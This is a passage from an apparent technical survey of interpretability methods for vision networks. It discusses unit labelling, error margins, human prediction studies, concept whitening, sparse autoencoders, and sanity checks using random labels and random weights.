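3. Use Concept Induction, a form of logical reasoning, to search for a description that is true of the positive examples and false of the negative ones.
4. Choose the description with the highest coverage, which is the share of all the examples that it classifies correctly.

Unlike a row of top patches, this procedure uses negative examples. But coverage is a weak score because it is the same as accuracy, which failed both of Oikarinen and colleagues' sanity checks. If a unit had 20 positive examples and 980 negative ones, a description that was false of every image would have a coverage of 98%. For unit 1, the third-ranked description, "bushes, bush", had a coverage of 99.3%, but only 48% of the images found by searching for that description activated the unit.

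Dalal and colleagues used each label as a search term in Google Images. They confirmed a label if at least 80% of the images in the main part of the results activated the unit at all, and 20 units had their labels confirmed. Unit 1 had the label "cross_walk", and 165 of 186 images (88.7%) activated it, compared with 28.9% of the images from searches for other labels.

The researchers had set aside a fifth of the search results for a second test of whether a unit's activations were higher for its own label than for the others. They were higher for 19 of the 20 units, all except unit 0, which was labeled "building". On the remaining images, unit 1 had a mean activation of 4.17 for crosswalks and 0.67 for everything else.

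They ran the same tests on labels from two other methods and concluded that Concept Induction did best, with 19 distinct labels that passed both tests. The language model GPT-4, which was given lists of the objects in the images, had 12, and CLIP-Dissect, which matches images to common English words, had five. However, more units had a passing label from GPT-4 (25) than from Concept Induction (19).

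Search results are also an imperfect test set. Most of the crosswalk images that did not activate unit 1 were computer graphics, and one showed mainly sky. In the 2023 study, a search for "edifice" returned pictures of a watch with that name. Errors like these lower a unit's measured recall. A search for another label may also return streets with crosswalks, which raises the apparent rate of false activations.

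### How often the units activate without the concept

The 80% rule has a bigger weakness, which is that it ignores how often a unit activates on other images. A unit that was active on everything would pass it with any label. Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024), in *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*, measured what was missing. For each label, they calculated the share of images without the concept that activate the unit, and called this the error margin. They used four thresholds, set as fractions of the unit's maximum activation:

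| Label | Units | Images with the concept, above 0 | Images without it, above 0 | Above 20% | Above 40% | Above 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central reservation | 43 | 95.5% | 85.0% | 58.0% | 19.7% | 2.9% |
| Building | 0 | 89.0% | 72.3% | 39.6% | 12.0% | 2.3% |
| Buffet | 62 | 83.6% | 32.7% | 12.4% | 3.7% | 0.8% |
| Skyscraper | 54 | 98.7% | 70.4% | 26.9% | 7.1% | 0.9% |
| Skyscraper | 22, 54 and 63 together | 95.4% | 29.1% | 3.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

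Unit 43 responds to 95.5% of the images of central reservations (the strips that divide highways), but also to 85.0% of the other images. A higher threshold reduces the false activations but must also lose some of the correct ones. For skyscrapers, requiring units 22, 54 and 63 to be active together works better. It lowers the rate of false activations from 70.4% to 29.1% and barely changes the share of skyscrapers detected. One would expect this if the layer spreads the concept over several units.

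A unit's error margin is the share of images without the proposed concept that still activate the unit, not the share of its activations that are wrong. Dalal and colleagues write that if unit 62 exceeds 20% of its maximum, the network has detected a buffet and is wrong in at most about 12.4% of cases, but 12.4% is the share of images without buffets that activate the unit. If 20 of 1,000 images show buffets and the unit responds to all of them, it also responds to about 121 of the other 980, so about 86% of its activations are wrong.

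The researchers checked their error margins on 1,050 images from ADE20K, after asking people to add missing labels. They tested 33 labels at four thresholds, and in 72 of the 132 tests the rate was significantly lower on ADE20K than on the web images. Some rates were higher, such as those above the 20% threshold for "buffet" (25.8%, up from 12.4%) and "cross_walk" (16.4%, up from 6.8%). A pooled test found a highly significant overall decrease, but it adds little because it included only labels that had already passed the individual tests. Error margins, like labels, depend on the image set, so anyone who relies on them should measure them on images like those the network will process.

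### Asking people to predict activations

Some experiments test whether looking at a unit's top images helps people predict its response to new ones, rather than testing a written label. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, showed participants two new photographs, one that strongly activates a unit and one that activates it very weakly, and asked them to pick the strongly activating one. The screen also showed reference images from both extremes of the unit's range, either natural photographs or synthetic images. The units came from Inception V1, an early convolutional network also known as GoogLeNet.

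Ten participants were 92% accurate with natural reference images and 82% accurate with synthetic ones, compared with 50% for guessing. They were also faster and more confident with the natural images. The advantage of natural images held in a second experiment with 23 participants, and there was no significant difference between experts and lay people. When participants saw only one strongly activating reference image, accuracy fell to 73% for natural images and 65% for synthetic ones.

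The researchers chose new photographs that activated the unit most strongly or most weakly because they wanted an upper bound on how helpful the images could be. A score of 92% therefore means that people can tell a unit's strongest activations from its weakest. They may still be unable to predict activations in the middle of the range, where a wrong label is most likely to fail.

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) used the same task to test whether larger networks have units that are easier to understand. They might, because a larger network has more units, so fewer concepts need to share one. The study covered 767 units from nine networks, which had between 6.8 million and 89 million parameters and were trained on between one million and 400 million images. More than 1,900 people recruited online gave over 130,000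 answers. Each trial showed nine strongly and nine weakly activating reference images.

Accuracy with natural images was about 80% for every network, and larger networks and more training data did not improve it. ConvNeXt and the vision transformers, the newest designs, did slightly worse than GoogLeNet. Natural images were again more helpful than synthetic ones. Accuracy fell sharply when the researchers made the task harder by choosing new photographs with less extreme activations.

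### Solving the task by elimination

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) object in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* that people can solve this task without understanding the unit. In one trial, the weakly activating reference images make it obvious that the unit does not detect corn. If one of the two new photographs resembles those images, a participant can reject it and choose the other without knowing what the unit responds to.

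One experiment tested whether elimination helps by replacing the strongly activating reference images with images from the middle of the unit's ranking (25,000th of 50,000). These carry little or no information about what the unit responds to, so accuracy should have dropped to 50% if elimination did not help. It was 60.0% for units from ResNet-50 (95% interval 58.1% to 62.0%) and 53.6% for units from ViT-B/32, a vision transformer (95% interval 51.3% to 55.9%). Elimination therefore helps, more for ResNet-50 than for ViT-B/32.

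In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%. Colin and colleagues reversed that order by subtracting the new baselines, which put ResNet-50 at 23 points above chance and ViT-B/32 at 27. The networks are nearly tied if each gain is instead divided by the points available above the baseline. ResNet-50 gained 58% of its 40 available points, and ViT-B/32 gained 57% of its 46.4. The control experiment is good evidence that small differences in the original scores mean little, but not that the transformer's units are easier to understand.

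Colin and colleagues designed two tasks that participants cannot solve by eliminating a wrong image. They replaced single units with sparse autoencoder features because a single unit can mix several meanings. Participants see nine images that strongly activate a feature, heatmaps of where it is active, and a synthetic image. In the first task, they click where they expect the feature to be active on a new image. In the second, they describe the feature in a sentence.

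The score for a click depends on the heatmap of the new image. If a share $p$ of the pixels have a value no higher than the clicked one, and $p_\mu$ is the same share for the average value of the heatmap, the score is

$$s=\begin{cases}0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p<p_\mu,\\[2mm] 0.5+0.5\,\dfrac{p-p_\mu}{1-p_\mu} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A click on a pixel of average value scores 0.5. If 70% of the pixels are below average, a click at the 91st percentile scores 0.85. The researchers treat 0.5 as chance, but random clicks would average $0.75-0.5\,p_\mu$, where $p_\mu$ is the fraction of pixels below average. In this example, that is 0.40. Random clicks score lower on features that are active in a small area, so scores aren't perfectly comparable between features.

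For the written descriptions, "plausibility" is the similarity between the text and crops from the nine images, as measured by CLIP. "Agreement" is the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature. The analysis covered 13,400 responses from 377 people about six vision transformers. Two had trained on labelled images, and the other four are foundation models, which learn general-purpose representations from very large collections:

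| Network | Training | Click score (out of 100) | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Labels | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Labels | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | Images and text | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | Images and text | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

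All four foundation models did worse than ViT-B, a network of matching size trained on labels. People were most confident when describing DINOv2's features, yet the model came last for clicks and for agreement, which suggests that how clear a feature seems is an unreliable way to judge it.

Networks whose features were active in small areas had much higher click scores, with a rank correlation of 0.91. The correlations between interpretability and how well a network classifies or segments images were all negative, between −0.48 and −0.77. Colin and colleagues conclude that interpretability is unrelated to performance on these tasks, but six networks are too few to show that, because a real trade-off of this size could easily miss statistical significance.

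The click task uses new images, but only ones where the feature is important to the network's prediction. It therefore tests whether people know where a feature will be active, but not whether they can tell when it will be inactive. The plausibility score doesn't test the written descriptions on new images. It compares them with crops from the same nine images that the participants saw, so a description that fits only those nine would still score well.

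### Replacing participants with image similarity

Experiments with people are slow and expensive. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) puts the cost of the 2023 study at $12,000 and proposes an automatic substitute. Its interpretability index is the average similarity between the five images that most activate a unit. The paper compares three measures of similarity: average colour, class label, and LPIPS, which compares the activations that two images produce in another trained network.

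To validate the approach, Klindt and colleagues simulated a participant in the two-image task. The simulation chooses whichever new photograph is most similar to any of the nine strongly activating reference images. When similarity was measured with LPIPS, its choices matched those of real participants fairly well for the early layers of ResNet-50, with an AUC of up to 0.71 (0.5 is chance). The match was worse in later layers, so they limited the rest of their analysis of that type of network to an early layer.

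A researcher would look in the later layers for units that respond to objects such as beds. Photographs of a four-poster, a bunk bed and a hospital bed have little in common in colour or texture, so a unit that responds reliably to beds could have a low index. A high index doesn't prove that a unit has a clear meaning either, because it shows only that the unit's top five images look alike. The same is true of many random directions, and the index excludes images that activate the unit less strongly.

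The index also doesn't produce a label to test on new images. It is useful for choosing which of several thousand units to examine first, at least in early layers. Zimmermann and others later built their own automated version of the task. According to Colin and colleagues, the automated scores correlate with human results, and the differences they show between networks come mainly from a minority of units that are very hard to interpret.

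## Replacing neurons with learned concept axes or sparse features

Units are often hard to name, because one unit may respond to several unrelated things and one concept may spread over many units. Researchers can instead describe a layer with different axes. Some retrain the network so that chosen axes line up with labelled concepts. Others learn a large set of directions, only a few of which are active on any input. Permutation importance and top-activating patches work on these axes as they do on units.

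### Concept whitening

Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, designed a layer to replace batch normalisation, a common step that rescales each unit to a standard mean and variance. Their layer also removes the correlations between units and then rotates the result towards the concepts.

To see how whitening removes correlations, take two units that each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. Their sum and their difference, each divided by $\sqrt2$, are uncorrelated and have variances of 1.9 and 0.1. Dividing both by their standard deviations gives two new axes with equal variance and no correlation. For a whole layer with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the operation is

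$$\psi(z)=W(z-\mu),\qquad W^\top W=\Sigma^{-1}.$$

Whitened data stay whitened after any rotation, which leaves the researcher free to choose where the axes point. If concept $j$ has $n_j$ example images with activations $z^{(j)}_i$, concept whitening looks for perpendicular axes $q_1,\dots,q_k$ of length 1 that maximise

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac1{n_j}\sum_{i=1}^{n_j}q_j^\top\psi\big(z^{(j)}_i\big).$$

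This gives the images of each concept the highest possible average value on their own axis.

For a single concept, with activations averaged over positions, the best axis points from the centre of the whitened data to the average of the concept's images. In the original units, this direction is $\Sigma^{-1}(m-\mu)$, where $m$ is the average activation of the concept's images. A least-squares concept probe finds the same direction if the concept images belong to the collection that supplies $\mu$ and $\Sigma$. A whitened axis is therefore closely related to a probe, but the network continues to train with the axis in place, and several concepts have to share one set of perpendicular axes.

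For most training steps, the network learns to classify scenes while the rotation stays fixed. After every 20 batches, training adjusts only the rotation, to align it more closely with the concepts. The concept images can come from a separate dataset, so the scene photographs need no concept labels. Chen and colleagues used objects cropped from MS COCO, which has labels for 80 kinds of object.

They put the new layer into four networks that had already learned to classify the 365 scene categories of the Places365 dataset, and trained each for one more pass through the data. Accuracy changed by at most 0.6 percentage points:

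| Network | Original accuracy | With concept whitening |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 53.6% | 53.3% |
| ResNet-18 | 54.5% | 53.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 54.7% | 54.9% |
| DenseNet-161 | 55.3% | 55.5% |

### How well the axes separate concepts

Chen and colleagues measured separation by dividing the average cosine similarity between images of different concepts by the similarity between images of the same concept. For seven concepts at layer 16 of ResNet-18, the ratio averaged 0.94 in an ordinary network and 0.35 with concept whitening. Adding a training loss for telling the concepts apart to an ordinary network lowered the ratio only to 0.85, so learning to classify concepts does not by itself make them perpendicular.

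Before the division, the similarity between different concepts was about 0.74 in the ordinary network and 0.05 in the whitened one. Together with the ratios, these figures imply that the similarity between images of the same concept also fell, from roughly 0.79 to 0.14. The low ratio is therefore evidence that whitening spreads the images out, but it would be about as low if the axes pointed in random directions, because rotating a set of vectors doesn't change the angles between them.

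AUC is better evidence that the axes match their concepts. Here it compares images of each concept with images of other kinds of object:

| Axis | AUC at layer 2 | AUC at layer 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 0.818 | 0.993 |
| Bed | 0.692 | 0.906 |
| Person | 0.757 | 0.966 |

Across 14 concepts, the whitened axes generally had higher AUCs than the best single filter or concept vectors fitted to an ordinary network. Part of this advantage may come from Chen and colleagues training the concept vectors to separate a concept's images from scene photographs, but testing them on separating the concept from the other 79 kinds of object.

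### A concept read from ten pictures

At layer 16, the ten images with the highest values on each axis all showed that axis's concept. At layer 2, the top images for "airplane" generally had a blue background with a white or grey object in the middle. Those for "bed" had warm colours, and those for "person" had dark backgrounds with vertical streaks of light. Chen and colleagues describe these patterns as lower-level characteristics that the network has learned as approximations of each concept.

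This explanation is plausible because a network can't compute much more than colour and simple texture in two layers. Chen and colleagues also followed two photographs through the layers. A blue bed ranked higher on the "airplane" axis than on the "bed" axis in the early layers, and the order reversed later. A sunset with warm colours started high on "bed" and low on "airplane", then fell on "bed" and rose on "airplane".

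But the patterns changed when the researchers reduced each activation map to a score differently. With the mean of the map, the top images for "person" showed dense textures instead of vertical lights. With the maximum, those for "bed" showed boundaries between colours instead of warm tones. Concept whitening uses the same score to train its axes, so the axes may have changed along with the ranking. In either case, the claim that the network represents beds by warm colours holds for some choices of score but not for others.

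The AUC of 0.692 for "bed" at layer 2 also shows that the top ten images are a poor guide to the rest of the axis. An image of another object scores higher than an image of a bed nearly a third of the time. "Blue background with a white object" is therefore a hypothesis based on ten pictures and two further examples. Photographs of gulls, sailing boats and snowy peaks against blue skies, or of airplanes in front of hangars, would test it. Changing the colour of the sky in a photograph without altering the airplane would be a more direct test.

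### Importance of a concept axis

Chen and colleagues also run a permutation test on the same network. They shuffle each axis's values across test images and report the ratio of the new loss to the original, $CI=e_{\text{switch}}/e_{\text{orig}}$. To measure how much a concept contributes to one class, they use a loss for telling that class from all the others, weighted so that both groups count equally. The ratio was near 1 for concepts unrelated to the class, such as "airplane" for "bedroom", and much higher for related concepts, such as "airplane" for "airfield" and "book" for "library". Because the shuffling happens inside the network, these ratios are evidence of how the classifier's output depends on each axis.

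Whitening should also reduce the problems that correlated units cause for permutation importance, since no axis can be predicted linearly from the others, but it doesn't remove them completely. For example, if one axis has the value $a$, distributed symmetrically around zero with variance 1, another with the value $a^2-1$ is uncorrelated with it but completely determined by it. The layer also computes correlations over all positions in all images, so two axes can still rise and fall together from image to image if they vary in opposite directions within each image. Chen and colleagues add that decorrelation may be too strict for concepts that really do appear together, such as airplanes and sky, and suggest allowing correlations within groups of related concepts.

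Named axes can leave out features that matter to a network's predictions. In a network that predicted from photographs whether skin lesions were malignant, Chen and colleagues assigned axes to "patient under 20" and "at least 10 mm across". Shuffling the age axis had almost no effect, while the size axis was more important than about three-quarters of the layer's 512 axes. The most important axis, number 76, had no label. The ten images that activated it most suggested that it responded to lesion borders, which doctors also examine. The researchers propose that a physician label images with irregular borders so that a later network could have an axis for them.

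### Information leakage

Mahinpei and colleagues criticise concept representations for carrying unintended information in addition to the named concept. This problem is called information leakage. Suppose an axis labelled "bed" has these values:

| Photograph | Value on the "bed" axis |
|---|---|
| Bed in a bedroom | 3 |
| Bed in a hospital ward | 2 |
| No bed | 0 |

The axis separates photographs with and without beds perfectly, so its AUC is 1. But the later layers can also use it to distinguish bedrooms from hospital wards, for example by treating any value above 2.5 as a bedroom. Shuffling the axis would then make "bedroom" predictions worse partly by removing information about the type of room, but a researcher who saw only the axis's label would attribute the whole effect to beds.

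Concept whitening limits one kind of leakage, because the "bed" axis can't be linearly correlated with any other axis. However, its objective rewards high average values on images of beds and does nothing to make those values equal. The "bed" axis can therefore also encode information about the room, as long as that information doesn't duplicate another axis. The example shows that high AUCs don't rule this out.

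A restricted shuffle can detect leakage. It exchanges values only among photographs with beds, and separately among those without, which preserves the information about whether a bed is present. If the classification loss still rises, the network uses other information on the axis. In the example, this shuffle would give some bedrooms the hospital value of 2, and a network that relied on the cutoff of 2.5 would misclassify them.

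### Sparse autoencoders

Concept whitening needs labelled concepts and a retrained network. A sparse autoencoder needs neither. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, trained them on vision transformers as follows:

1. Run images through the frozen network and record the activation vector of each patch token at one layer. Subtract the mean vector and scale each result to length 1.
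2. Pass each vector $x$ through an encoder, which computes $f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{dec}})+b_{\text{enc}})$. ReLU sets negative values to zero. The result has many more entries than $x$, and each entry is the activation of one feature.
3. Rebuild the vector as $\hat x=W_{\text{dec}}f(x)+b_{\text{dec}}$. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that belongs to one feature.
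4. Adjust all the weights to minimise $\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_k f_k(x)$.

The first term of this loss penalises reconstruction errors, and the second penalises feature activations. A larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer features active on each patch. One of these autoencoders for CLIP had 24,576 features.

To find features for a part of an image, Stevens and colleagues select some patches, add up each feature's activations across them and keep the features with the highest totals. They then look at the images in a larger collection that most activate those features. One CLIP feature responded to Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana beach, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. A DINOv2 feature also responded to pictures of Brazil, but the ImageNet images that activated it most showed lamps, so they rejected the label "Brazil".

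Here the top images corrected a label based on even fewer pictures. A few flags and landmarks can't establish the CLIP feature's precision or recall. Stevens and colleagues also conclude that DINOv2 has no comparable features for countries. Failing to find one among an autoencoder's features is weaker evidence, since the autoencoder may have missed it or split it among several features.

They then test their labels by changing a feature inside the network. They encode $x$, record the reconstruction error $e=x-\hat x$, alter one feature, decode the result and add the error back. If feature $k$ has direction $d_k$ and its activation changes from $f_k$ to $f_k'$, most of the terms cancel, leaving

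$$x'=x+(f_k'-f_k)\,d_k.$$

The edit therefore moves the activation along a single direction. If the feature's activation stays the same, so does the network's output, so reconstruction errors can't be mistaken for an effect of the feature. Stevens and colleagues report that changing features for bird markings predictably changed the predicted species. In a network that labels the regions of a scene, they could suppress "sand" or "grass" while preserving the other elements.

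Setting a feature to zero may not remove the whole concept, because other features and the reconstruction error may also contain information about it.

### Aircraft parts and class selectivity

*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) applied a sparse autoencoder to a ConvNeXt network that recognised 70 families of aircraft with 92.2% accuracy. The network's final activation maps have 7 × 7 positions and 768 units. The autoencoder turned the vector at each position into 8,192 features, which preserved 99.78% of the variance on test images.

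For each feature, Sharma collected the 50 test patches with the highest activations. He ranked the features by their average activation on these patches, inspected the top 100 and chose eight that were easy to interpret and covered different parts of aircraft. He measured class selectivity as the share of the 50 patches that came from the most common class. For a feature he associated with rear landing gear, all 50 patches came from the Boeing 737. For one he associated with the struts between biplane wings, 98% came from the de Havilland DH-82. For one he associated with flap track fairings, the housings under an aircraft's wings, the most common class accounted for 36%.

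High class selectivity makes it harder to name the part a feature responds to. If every top patch shows a Boeing 737, the feature could respond to landing gear in general, to the 737's landing gear or to some other property of that aircraft. Sharma notes that the landing-gear feature also responded to engine regions. Testing the feature on photographs of other aircraft's landing gear and of 737s in flight with their landing gear retracted would help to separate these explanations. The top patches also don't show how many other 737s don't activate the feature. Because patches are ranked individually, several may come from the same photograph.

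Sharma also tested whether the features affected predictions. He blurred parts of the images and, separately, set features to zero in the network:

| Change | Drop in correct class's score | Drop with a random target | Predictions changed | Changed with a random target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur the top patch | 0.478 | 0.080 | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Blur the 3 × 3 patches around it | 4.503 | 1.074 | 22.0% | 4.5% |
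| Suppress the feature at that position | 0.007 | 0.000 | 0% | 0% |
| Suppress the feature everywhere | 0.098 | 0.000 | 0% | 0% |

Blurring the larger area had a considerable effect, but that area covers up to 18% of the image, so blurring it also removes whatever else is there. The random areas used for comparison may also contain more sky, even though Sharma cropped the photographs to the aircraft. Random areas on the aircraft would have been a fairer control.

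Sharma tested each feature's own effect by suppressing it, and no prediction changed in 400 tests (50 for each of the eight features). Suppressing a feature at one position had a tiny effect, partly because the network next averages over all 49 positions, but suppressing it everywhere also changed very little. Sharma concludes that the features help locate regions that matter for predictions, while the evidence inside the classifier is spread over several features. He suggests removing groups of related features next, which would address the same problem as grouped permutation.

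### Are sparse features easier to interpret?

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* compares sparse features with ordinary neurons in a blind rating experiment. The researchers and 16 people from outside the field saw displays for both, mixed together, and judged whether each display had a clear meaning. Both groups of raters found the features more interpretable than the neurons in every layer. Ratings were lowest in the middle layers, where some features seemed to respond to things like the gap between two objects.

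These ratings measure how convincing the displays are, but the paper also tested faithfulness. It selected small sets of features or neurons that together account for a class score, replaced the rest with their median values and measured how much of the score remained. Averaged over sets of different sizes, features preserved 94.1% of the score for a standard vision transformer, and neurons preserved 61.4%. For CLIP, the figures were 82.3% and 32.4%. Sparse features therefore explained the score much more compactly than neurons did. However, part of that explanation may not correspond to any nameable concept, because the method can also count the reconstruction error as a component.

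Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. They adapted a test from work on language models that measures how well a written explanation predicts a feature's activations. A captioning model first describes each cell of a 4 × 4 grid over an image. A language model then reads captions and activations from five strongly activating images, proposes a label, and uses it to predict activations for the captions of five other strongly activating images and five random ones. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

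They tested three kinds of sparse autoencoder on three datasets and three networks. Averaging their nine results for each kind gives:

| Autoencoder | Features active at once | Variance reconstructed | Prediction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 50% | 96% | 0.26 |
| TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features | 20% | 94% | 0.08 |
| Matching pursuit, which adds features one at a time | 0.8% | 95% | 0.35 |

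Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that a short description will predict a feature's activations. Other common measures were no better guides, and few of them correlated strongly with each other. One measure designed to detect features with a single meaning did not correlate closely with the prediction score.

The low scores could also come from the captions, which discard visual detail and carry the captioning model's mistakes over to the label and the predictions, as Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge. Their check against human judgements used only 16 people and two features. On 14 images, the language model's scores had a correlation of 0.62 with people's scores, with a 95% interval from 0.13 to 0.87. The standard autoencoders were hardly sparse, with half of their features active at once, and the sparsest kind of autoencoder scored highest. The results are a reason to test individual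 features, but they can't show that sparse features are worse than the original neurons, because the main comparison leaves those neurons out.

In theory, sparse methods can recover separate properties under some conditions. In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) model an image as generated from hidden properties, only $k$ of which are active at a time. They prove that an ideally trained classifier preserves enough information to recover each property if it has enough units and distinguishes between all combinations of $k$ properties. With too few units for the task, the best representation generally distorts the properties in a way that no set of straight directions can undo. Nobody has a complete list of the properties in real photographs, so it is difficult to check which case applies.

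### FaCT: building the features into the network

The features of an ordinary sparse autoencoder approximate a network's activations, but the network still computes its answer from the original activations. In *FaCT*, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) instead put the autoencoder inside the network and discard the reconstruction error. The later layers receive only activations reconstructed from the features, so every class score depends on the features alone.

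Their networks use B-cos units, which have no constant terms. If $\hat w$ is a unit's weight vector, scaled to length 1, its output is

$$(\hat w\cdot x)\,|\cos(\hat w,x)|^{B-1}.$$

The second factor is larger for inputs that point in the same direction as the weights. For one image, this factor is a number, so each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs. Multiplying the weights through the later layers gives each feature a contribution to a class score, and the contributions add up exactly to the score. In one photograph of a school bus, a feature for the colour yellow contributed 4.3% of the score for that class. The same calculation in the earlier layers divides each feature's activation among the pixels. This could help with "Elsewhere" features, for which the region of high activation isn't what causes the activation.

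A feature's exact contribution can differ from the effect of removing it, because the weights change with the input. For example, with $B=2$, $\hat w=(0.6,0.8)$ and two features with activations of 3 and 4, the input points in the same direction as the weights, so the cosine is 1 and the output is 1.8 + 3.2 = 5. Setting the first feature to zero reduces the weighted sum to 3.2 and the cosine to 0.8, which gives an output of 2.56. The output falls by 2.44, more than the feature's contribution of 1.8.

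Parchami-Araghi and colleagues therefore also tested the contributions by deletion. Removing features in order of contribution lowered class scores and accuracy faster than ordering them by other importance measures. Halfway through the network, deleting just a few features sharply reduced accuracy, because a small set of features contributed to every decision. When the researchers kept that set in place, ordering by contribution still worked better than ordering by the other measures.

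FaCT's accuracy on ImageNet was less than three percentage points below that of the original B-cos networks. In a user study, 38 volunteers rated its features much easier to interpret than B-cos channels. Showing which pixels contributed to a feature raised the ratings for early layers further, by about 0.5 points on a five-point scale. Some simple features, such as upward curves, were hard to recognise from the images alone.

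To score features without people, the researchers introduced the C²-score. It uses DINOv2 to describe the pixels that activate feature $k$ in each image $I$, giving a vector $E_{k,I}$. If $S_{k,I}$ is the share of the feature's total activation that comes from that image, its consistency is

$$\sum_{I\ne J}S_{k,I}\,S_{k,J}\cos(E_{k,I},E_{k,J}).$$

The C²-score averages feature consistency over all features and subtracts the consistency of a feature with random heatmaps. In one comparison, the score was 0.37 for FaCT and 0.09 for B-cos channels.

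Unlike scores based on labelled parts, this one can detect a consistent feature that nobody has annotated. But images with high activations count the most, so it can miss a different meaning at lower activations. It also depends on which images DINOv2 represents as similar. Because the sum leaves out pairs of an image with itself, a feature that is equally active on only two images can't score above 0.5 before the subtraction, however consistent it is. With ten images, the limit is 0.9.

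### What a change of axes costs

Concept whitening produces axes with known labels, but those axes explain a retrained network, which may reach its decisions differently from the original even if its accuracy is similar. Two classifiers that are each 54% accurate could disagree on many photographs, and even identical predictions could rest on different evidence. The whitened network's axes are therefore only indirect evidence about a network already in use, though this matters little to someone who plans to use the whitened network itself.

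A sparse autoencoder leaves the original network unchanged but reconstructs its activations imperfectly, and even a small error can matter. Sharma's autoencoder missed 0.22% of the variance. The average unit in a layer of 768 accounts for 0.13%, so the missing part could contain as much variation as one or two units. An autoencoder that reconstructed 95% of the variance would miss the equivalent of about 38 units. The missing part could include a rare but decisive property, because the training loss gives little weight to directions with low variance.

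Researchers can measure the effect of reconstruction error by feeding the reconstructed activations to the later layers and recording how much the classification loss rises and what share of predictions change. Sharma used such a baseline to separate the effect of suppressing a feature from the effect of the reconstruction. For a retrained network, researchers can similarly compare its predictions with the original network's on each image. If the predictions often differ on photographs of bedrooms, the importance of a "bed" axis in the new network is poor evidence of how important beds are to the original.

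## Testing the faithfulness measure with known answers

A measure of faithfulness, such as the increase in loss caused by reconstruction error, can be wrong. Checking it requires knowing how well the explanation matches the network, which nobody knows for a network trained on photographs. Researchers therefore test their measures on cases where they already know part of the answer. They use random labels, networks with random weights, and artificial images in which they decide which concepts determine the class.

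### Random labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes on ELMo, a text model, to predict whether each word was a noun, a verb or one of 43 other types. For comparison, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random type, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Grammar is no help in predicting these random types, so a probe has to recognise each word and memorise its type. They call the difference between the two accuracies the probe's "selectivity", which is unrelated to the selectivity of a unit:

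| Probe | Real types | Random types | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probes are equally accurate on the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden units could have got most of its accuracy by memorising words. Accounting for accuracy on the control task can also reverse a comparison between layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% and 96.6%), but the gap between its real-task and control-task accuracy was larger on the second (31.4 points, compared with 26.0).

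Hewitt and Liang's control works because the same words appear in the training and test data. *Refit the Probe* (2026) instead shuffled labels between whole sequences, and its control probes did no better than guessing. That helps to rule out mistakes in the evaluation, but it can't measure how much a probe gains by memorising, because memorised labels are useless on new sequences. Shuffling "bed" labels between photographs has the same limitation. A closer equivalent to Hewitt and Liang's control would be to give each of 365 scene categories a random yes or no and train a probe to predict it. If this probe does almost as well as the "bed" probe, the "bed" probe may simply have memorised which scenes contain beds, such as bedrooms and hotel rooms.

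*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best model for such a control only memorises, so the task may be too unlike real language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the random types dropped substantially when the activations came from a randomised network. Control accuracy therefore depends on the layer as well as the probe, and a small difference in accuracy between the real task and the control may mean only that the layer makes words easy to identify.

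### Networks with random weights

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) summarises two checks that Adebayo and colleagues proposed in 2018 for explanations that highlight important pixels. One replaces the network's weights with random values, and the other trains the network on shuffled labels. If the explanation barely changes, it can't be describing what the network learned. Guided backpropagation and deconvolution, which both highlight pixels, failed the check with random weights. An explanation needs to pass both checks to be informative, but passing them doesn't guarantee that it is.

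The result can depend on which weights the researcher randomises. Cedro and Chlebus reset ten randomly chosen layers, while *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reset only the last three layers of VGG-16. One of the methods introduced in the latter paper barely responded. The paper attributes this to values growing so large on their way back through the network that the last layers hardly affect the result.

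Suppose a researcher tests concept-based explanations by randomising every layer after the one that contains the bed unit. The network's predictions become meaningless, but the unit's activations stay the same, because the network computes them before it reaches those layers. The unit's top-activating patches and its permutation importance for a "bed" probe therefore don't change either, so neither can show how the network reaches its decisions. Shuffling the unit's activations inside the network passes this test, because the effect on the class scores depends on the later layers.

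### Planted concepts

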